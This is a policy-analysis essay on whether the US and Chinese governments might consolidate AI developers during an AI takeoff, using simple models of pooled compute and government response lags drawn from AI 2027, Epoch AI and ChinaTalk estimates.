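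Readers in China may have seen little of the prediction about their country. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* examines articles, videos and posts from the first days after publication. Many of these focused on the technology and left out DeepCent and the race with the United States. Chinese officials could have read the original, but early public discussion put little pressure on them to act on it.

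### Putting odds on nationalization

The games and scenarios do not give a probability of nationalization in either country, but Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors do estimate when the technology might arrive. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year for an AI that could replace the best human programmers, though their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2030. They also thought progress after 2026 could be up to about five times faster or slower than in their scenario. At the slow end, events that take a month in the scenario would take about five months, which would give officials in both countries more time to respond.

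Anyone who asks forecasters about nationalization has to define it carefully, because otherwise two people could give the same probability while expecting completely different things. Under a strict definition, the forced sale of OpenBrain's compute would not count, because the company loses most of what it needs to compete but keeps its private owners. Under a looser definition, even the government's stake in Intel might count.

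Estimates would also depend on how fast people expect AI to improve. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point to a 2022 forecasting tournament in which both experts and professional forecasters underestimated AI progress on questions about abilities and compute that came due in 2024 and 2025. A forecaster who thinks a state takeover of AI is unlikely before 2030 might think so because they expect slow progress, and might give a very different answer if asked to assume a fast takeoff.

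Forecasters could test claim (b) by estimating two probabilities. The first is the chance that the American government merges two frontier developers within a year of a Chinese merger. The second is the chance that it does so in a year when China's developers remain separate but the technology is equally advanced. If the two estimates were close, that would mean the forecasters expect American officials to act mainly for reasons other than a Chinese merger.

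## How takeoff speed changes the value of earlier control

Suppose China's government brings its AI developers under one command several months before the American government can do the same. The value of those months depends on how much compute the merged project gains and how much of the takeoff remains. Two simple models, one of compute and one of time, help separate these effects. Both use round numbers for illustration and do not predict what either government will do.

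### A model of pooled compute

If the world's AI compute is 100 units, American companies have 70, and the leading American developer uses 20. Chinese companies have 12, and the leading Chinese developer uses 3. The other 18 are elsewhere.

| Situation | Largest American project | Largest Chinese project | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country pools | 20 | 3 | 6.7 to 1 |
| Only China pools | 20 | 12 | 1.7 to 1 |
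| Both countries pool | 70 | 12 | 5.8 to 1 |

Chinese consolidation removes three-quarters of the American leader's advantage, even though the world's supply of chips stays the same. American consolidation then restores most of that advantage. Washington could also consolidate only partially. If the leader absorbed one rival with 16 units, it would have 36, three times as much as China.

Beijing gains less from pooling China's compute if one company already has a large share of it. The leading company starts with a quarter of the national total, so pooling gives it four times as much. If it started with half, pooling would only double its compute. ByteDance may have a large share. Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reports that the company was considering capital spending of up to $70 billion in 2026, more than double the previous year's.

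Even after pooling, the Chinese project has less compute than the American leader, 12 units against 20. If only compute mattered, China would still fall behind, but more slowly. To catch up, it would also need better methods, a stolen model, or a slowdown by the American leader.

### The model with forecast and measured shares

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, gives similar numbers. It projects that at the end of 2027 the leading American developer would have 20 percent of the world's AI compute and a unified Chinese effort would have 12 percent, again a ratio of 1.7 to 1. The five largest American developers together would have about 65 percent, so merging them would raise the ratio to 5.4 to 1.

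The scenario also shows that pooling compute can achieve little against a growing opponent. In mid-2026 the merged Chinese effort has almost half of China's compute, or about 6 percent of the world's. Dean estimates the American leader's share at about 14 percent over the following months, 2.3 times as much. China then spends a year and a half concentrating nearly all its chips in one place, but the American leader still has 1.7 times as much compute because its share has grown too.

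Real shares are harder to establish. Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025:

| Developer | Best estimate | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
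| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Together the five used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Companies had bought about 20 million worldwide by then, though perhaps only 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI's share of those running was therefore 10 to 15 percent, below the 20 percent in the illustration.

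For China, the answer depends on which chips count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world total, or about a million H100-equivalents. That leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and arrives at 2.8 million, with a likely range of 1.8 to 4.8 million:

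- 904,000 from Chinese chipmakers, mostly Huawei
- about 460,000 that Chinese companies imported legally
- about 452,000 that smugglers brought in
- about 1,026,000 that Chinese companies rent in other countries

A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on the work Chinese models do rather than on chip sales, also came to about 2.8 million. ChinaTalk admits that both figures could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

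The next table applies the pooling model to these figures, assuming, as in the illustration, that China's leading developer has a quarter of the national total.

| What counts as Chinese compute | Total | OpenAI against China's leader | OpenAI against a merged China | Five merged American developers against a merged China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies own (Epoch AI) | 1.0 million | 7.0 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 | 6.1 to 1 |
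| All chips inside China (ChinaTalk) | 1.8 million | 3.9 to 1 | About equal | 3.4 to 1 |
| Chips inside China and rented abroad (ChinaTalk) | 2.8 million | 2.5 to 1 | 0.6 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 |

On ChinaTalk's widest count of Chinese compute, a fully merged Chinese project would have had 1.6 times as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025. This comparison favors China because OpenAI's figure covers only what one developer uses, while China's total includes chips used for video recommendations and cloud customers. The US government could also draw on compute beyond OpenAI's. According to Epoch AI, the five largest American cloud and internet companies owned 71 percent of the world's compute by the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Their 2025 total was about 14 million H100-equivalents, five times ChinaTalk's widest count for China.

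Shares also depend on the unit of measurement. A European scenario study, also called *Compute Forecast*, reports that in Epoch AI's data China's share is 11.5 percent instead of 5 when measured by the electricity the chips need. China's older chips do less with each watt, so counting power stations and data centers makes the country look stronger than it is.

These figures are a year old, and both sides have grown since. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's compute to roughly quadruple again in 2026, to about 7 million. Chinese AI computing capacity grew 146 percent in the year to September 2026, according to the Bulgarian newspaper *24 Chasa*. If both figures are right, a merged China would still have roughly as much compute as the leading American developer, but no longer clearly more.

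If takeoff lasts several years, the American leader might not need a government merger, because customer spending could concentrate American compute before any official orders it. In a scenario from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's compute, and their share grows by a third each year. They would have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five.

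### Why pooled chips are worth less than their sum

The model treats every unit of compute as equally useful to the merged project. In practice, a developer that receives its rivals' chips can use only some of them, and not immediately.

The main reason is that China's stock of chips is mixed, with Huawei chips, chips from at least nine smaller Chinese makers, and several generations of Nvidia products. Nvidia H20s, which are good at running finished models but weak at training new ones, account for about 224,000 H100-equivalents of its legal imports. ChinaTalk also notes that Nvidia does not service smuggled chips, so large clusters of them may be hard to keep working.

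Software does not move easily between these chips either. Global Times' *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (2026) reports that a state research institute calls compatibility between different chips a major obstacle and says moving a model from one platform to another is costly. The article also reports, as a hopeful example, that when SenseTime released a small model in November 2026, more than ten Chinese chipmakers had it running on their products the same day. But running a finished model is much easier than training a large one across all those products together.

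American developers would have the same trouble. Anthropic's largest site, in Indiana, uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips, Google trains on chips it designs itself, and OpenAI relies mostly on Nvidia. A merged American project would have more compute than a Chinese one, but it would also have to combine at least three families of chips.

Distance between computing sites is a smaller problem if Chinese engineers' claims are right. Liu Yunjie, a senior network scientist, wrote in a Communist Party journal in October 2026 that training tests across sites 2,000 kilometers apart had reached 98 percent of the efficiency of a single site, according to Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*. Such tests do not prove that the method works for a frontier model. Liu was also arguing for a national network to connect these sites, and he acknowledged that existing networks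 have shortcomings.

Chips in other countries are harder to include in a merged project. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips abroad for large training runs, because signals take too long to travel. One reader objected that delay matters little for training and that rules against sending Chinese user data abroad are the larger barrier. For a merged project, the owner's nationality may matter most, because Beijing can't order a data center in Malaysia to give one Chinese company's chips to another.

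Many chips are also already in use. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers, so a project that used all of it for research would have to cut off hundreds of millions of users. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that some of the compute that runs a developer's models is outside the developer's control because a cloud company operates it for its own customers. China has both a surplus and a shortage of computing power. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) reports that the spare chips are often the wrong type, in the wrong region or free at the wrong time.

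If a leading developer can use only half of the compute it receives from others, China's merged project in the model has 7.5 useful units instead of 12, and the American leader's advantage is 2.7 to 1 instead of 1.7 to 1. If China can use only a quarter, the advantage is 3.8 to 1. In the first weeks after a merger, the usable fraction may be close to zero, because engineers have to move data, rewrite software and connect networks before the new chips contribute anything. If the takeoff ends before they finish this work, the merger will have added little compute.

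### A model of response time

The second model compares the length of the takeoff with each government's response lag. As in the earlier example, assume that China needs three months to respond and the United States nine, and that both recognize the takeoff on its first day. These lags are assumptions, and recorded response times in both countries range from hours to years, depending on what officials wanted.

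AI 2027 suggests a reasonable range of about two months to five years for the takeoff. The takeoff lasts about a year in the scenario, and the forecasters think it could go up to five times faster or slower.

| Length of takeoff | China has control for | The United States has control for | Only China has control for | As a share of the takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None of it | None of it | None of it | 0% |
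| 6 months | Last 3 months | None of it | 3 months | 50% |
| 9 months | Last 6 months | None of it | 6 months | 67% |
| 12 months | Last 9 months | Last 3 months | 6 months | 50% |
| 5 years | Last 57 months | Last 51 months | 6 months | 10% |

In a two-month takeoff, neither government acts in time, and the developers make the important decisions. In takeoffs of three to nine months, only China acts in time. In longer takeoffs, both governments act in time, and China's six-month head start becomes a smaller share of the takeoff as its length increases. The difference between the two countries therefore matters most at middle speeds, and is greatest when the takeoff lasts nine months, which is how long the United States needs to respond.

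The model weights every month equally, but progress speeds up during a takeoff. AI 2027 measures this with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster research on AI methods moves than it would with human researchers alone. Dean lists average multipliers of 4, 10, 50 and 2,000 for the four quarters of 2027. If these numbers are taken literally, about 97 percent of the year's progress happens in the last three months.

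In that case, an American government that gained control after nine months would have missed three-quarters of the takeoff's twelve months but only 3 percent of the progress, and China's head start would be worth much less than it appears in the table. But some early decisions are hard to reverse. A government in control from the fourth month could protect its developers' models from theft and move chips to one site in time for the last three months, while a government that took control in the tenth month would have to work with whatever the companies had built.

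### Different lags and late warnings

The next table changes the response lags and shows the share of the takeoff during which only China has control.

| Assumption | China's lag | American lag | 2-month takeoff | 12-month takeoff | 5-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3 months | 9 months | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| China has control before the takeoff | None | 9 months | 100% | 75% | 15% |
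| Both have control before the takeoff | None | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both learn of the takeoff 4 months late | 7 months | 13 months | 0% | 42% | 10% |
| Only Washington learns 4 months late | 3 months | 13 months | 0% | 75% | 17% |
| Merging takes longer in both countries | 9 months | 18 months | 0% | 25% | 15% |

Preparation changes the result most. If Beijing already controls its developers on the first day, its advantage is greatest in the fastest takeoff, which is the opposite of the original model's result.

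China has taken some steps in this direction. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the industry ministry announced it could monitor computing power nationwide in a coordinated way. The next month the Party and the government published guidelines for a single national computing network. But officials who can see which data centers have spare capacity still can't make a private company give its chips to a rival. China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) says the wider plan to join the country's compute into one grid will take decades. The grid would therefore be unfinished if takeoff happened in the next few years.

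The United States could prepare too. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) describes how the government might use the Defense Production Act to claim so much compute that nobody outside its project could train a frontier model. The companies' ownership would not change, but they could no longer compete. She notes that experts dispute whether this would work without Congress or the courts. Settling that question in advance could cut the government's lag from months to weeks.

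Governments could recognize a takeoff late because developers keep their best AI systems secret. In the text of AI 2027 that Manuel reposted, only a small part of OpenBrain, a few dozen American officials and a number of Chinese spies know what the company's new AI can do in January 2027. Beijing might therefore learn of an American takeoff before most of Washington does. In the model, if Washington alone is delayed by four months, the United States never gains control during a twelve-month takeoff.

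Even an honest developer might give little warning. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that new abilities can surprise the people who train a model and that future improvements may come in jumps. She recommends that a government project require reports at regular intervals, after every large increase in computing effort, and whenever a model shows an ability on a fixed list.

Her example for emergencies is a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Such a system could remove delays between an agency and the president, but it would not help if the company had not yet told anyone.

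The last row of the table is probably the most realistic for consolidation, because combining chips and teams would take many months in both countries. With lags of 9 and 18 months, China's advantage almost disappears in a takeoff of less than a year and is greatest in one that lasts 18 months.

The US and Chinese governments can each stop a developer quickly enough even during a two-month takeoff, if they know it is happening. Earlier control therefore matters only for measures that take longer than a stop order.

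### A lead longer than the takeoff

Both models assume that the two countries' developers go through the takeoff together. If the American leader is well ahead, they do not.

Suppose the American lead is seven months. In a two-month takeoff, the leading American developer finishes five months before the Chinese developer begins. In a twelve-month takeoff, the Chinese developer begins after seven months, so the two overlap for five. In a five-year takeoff, they overlap for almost the whole period.

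When the American lead is longer than the takeoff, taking control quickly gives Chinese officials command of developers that haven't yet begun their own takeoff. Officials can pool chips to help them start sooner, but a merger that takes nine months would come too late. The outcome then depends on who controls the leading American developer, which could be its managers, the US government or, after a theft, partly China.

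Beijing's control over AI might still be useful if an American takeoff began. Beijing could try to steal the model or sabotage the data centers. It doesn't need a merged AI industry for either, but a successful theft could end the American lead in a single day, and China would then benefit from already having its compute under one command.

### Who gains from a fast takeoff

Writers disagree about whether speed favors governments or companies. One argument is that a fast takeoff favors governments whose powers are already in force, because nobody has time to create new ones. Barnett and Scher want countries to build the legal and technical means to halt AI development before they agree that a halt is necessary, because those means would take too long to build in an emergency. Gruetzemacher and colleagues similarly recommend preparing a nationalization law that a president could use at very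 short notice.

China has more informal powers of this kind than the United States, but almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were on American soil in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment. An American order to data centers could therefore stop most of the world's frontier training, while a Chinese order could stop only the smaller share in China. So China would not necessarily gain most even if standing powers decided the outcome.

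The opposing argument is that a fast takeoff favors whichever private developer is ahead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that if a takeoff lasted only days or weeks, the first project would almost certainly finish before any other began. AI 2027 adds a political reason. In its scenario, the trailing American companies ask for immediate regulation in July 2027 to slow OpenBrain, but they are too late because OpenBrain already has the president's support.

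That example also shows a weakness in the argument. OpenBrain wins partly because the president backs it. Its managers keep the government informed because they think the executive branch is the only body that can still stop them. Bostrom himself expected governments to nationalize any project on their territory that they believed was close to a takeoff. A private leader benefits from speed only if officials don't recognize the takeoff in time or choose not to act.

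The two arguments therefore assume different levels of preparation. In the timing model, a two-month takeoff leaves the developers in charge if both governments have prepared nothing. If a government has a tested order ready and a developer has to report what it is building, the same takeoff leaves that government in charge.

A third group of writers expects a slow takeoff to let Washington catch up. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke's account of soft nationalization depends on a slow takeoff, because the government adds measures one at a time as the stakes rise. Barnett and Scher likewise see no credible way for light regulation to last once AI becomes important to the military and the economy. If they are right, a slow takeoff would bring American control even if Beijing did nothing, and China's earlier start would give it an advantage of only a few months.

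But a long takeoff also gives China time to work on its biggest weakness, its supply of chips. The AI Futures Project forecasts that China's share of world compute will rise from 11 percent in 2026 to nearly 16 percent by the end of the decade. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* casts doubt on this, estimating that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the figure could fall to about 1 percent by 2028 if China can't get foreign memory chips. In that case, the United States could catch up in state control while extending its lead in hardware.

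### How far behind China is

The length of the US lead determines whether the two countries' takeoffs would overlap. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated from models' combined scores on many tests that Chinese models had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. That average is close to the six months that AI 2027 assumed, but the estimate covers only models that outsiders can test.

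Chinese developers may also be further behind American ones than they appear, because some of them use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had stopped unauthorized distillation by several Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the gains in its Kimi K3 model and credits changes to the model's design. If distillation explains much of China's progress, Chinese developers could stay close behind an American leader that sells its models but would fall further behind one that stopped releasing them, as a company in a takeoff probably would.

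Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that action against distillation would first affect smaller updates to Chinese models. The November rule on rented chips would do more harm to the large training runs behind new flagship models.

The rule could greatly affect the pooling model. Chips rented abroad make up more than a third of ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese compute. If Chinese companies lost all of them, the pooled total would fall from 2.8 million H100-equivalents, well above OpenAI's 2025 level, to 1.8 million, about equal to it.

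The real loss will probably be smaller, because the rule exempts small customers and because American officials will consider license requests case by case. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centers than other Chinese developers, which train on a mix of Nvidia and domestic chips. He called 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Huawei's systems can stay reliable during long training runs.

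If they can, pooling will become easier, because more of China's chips will be in China and use the same software. If they can't, the American lead could grow to a year or more. A takeoff would then have to last longer than a year for the Chinese part to begin before the American part ended.

### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

A fast takeoff requires AI systems that make AI research much faster. The signs of faster progress are hard to interpret. By early 2025, the research group METR had found that the length of programming tasks the best models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months since 2024. AI 2027 based its dates partly on this trend.

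The trend alone does not show that AI is speeding up progress, because developers were also buying far more chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, which could explain much of the improvement. Better evidence would be research that advanced faster while compute and staff stayed the same. Researchers' own impressions are less reliable. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved much since then, but the trial shows why a company's estimate of its own speedup needs checking.

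Even very capable AI researchers would have to wait for experiments to run. In AI 2027, the leading company has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at 30 times normal speed, but its research on methods goes only four times faster than normal. Later, that research goes ten times faster than normal, but overall progress is only about five times faster because the supply of chips grows at its usual pace. Dean therefore expects the leader to use 35 percent of its compute for experiments by late 2027 and only 6 percent to run its AI researchers.

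Pooling developers' compute is more useful in a takeoff than in ordinary times. A developer with too few researchers may have trouble making good use of its rivals' chips, but once AI does the research, the developer has more ideas than it can test, and each additional chip lets it test more of them.

Limits on compute could also slow a takeoff down. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, they can keep quadrupling their compute every year only if worldwide spending on chips and data centers more than doubles annually. That spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and it could grow that fast only if AI first made the whole economy grow much faster. Otherwise developers would have to rely on better methods and chips, and a takeoff that began in the late 2020s would be more likely to last years than months.
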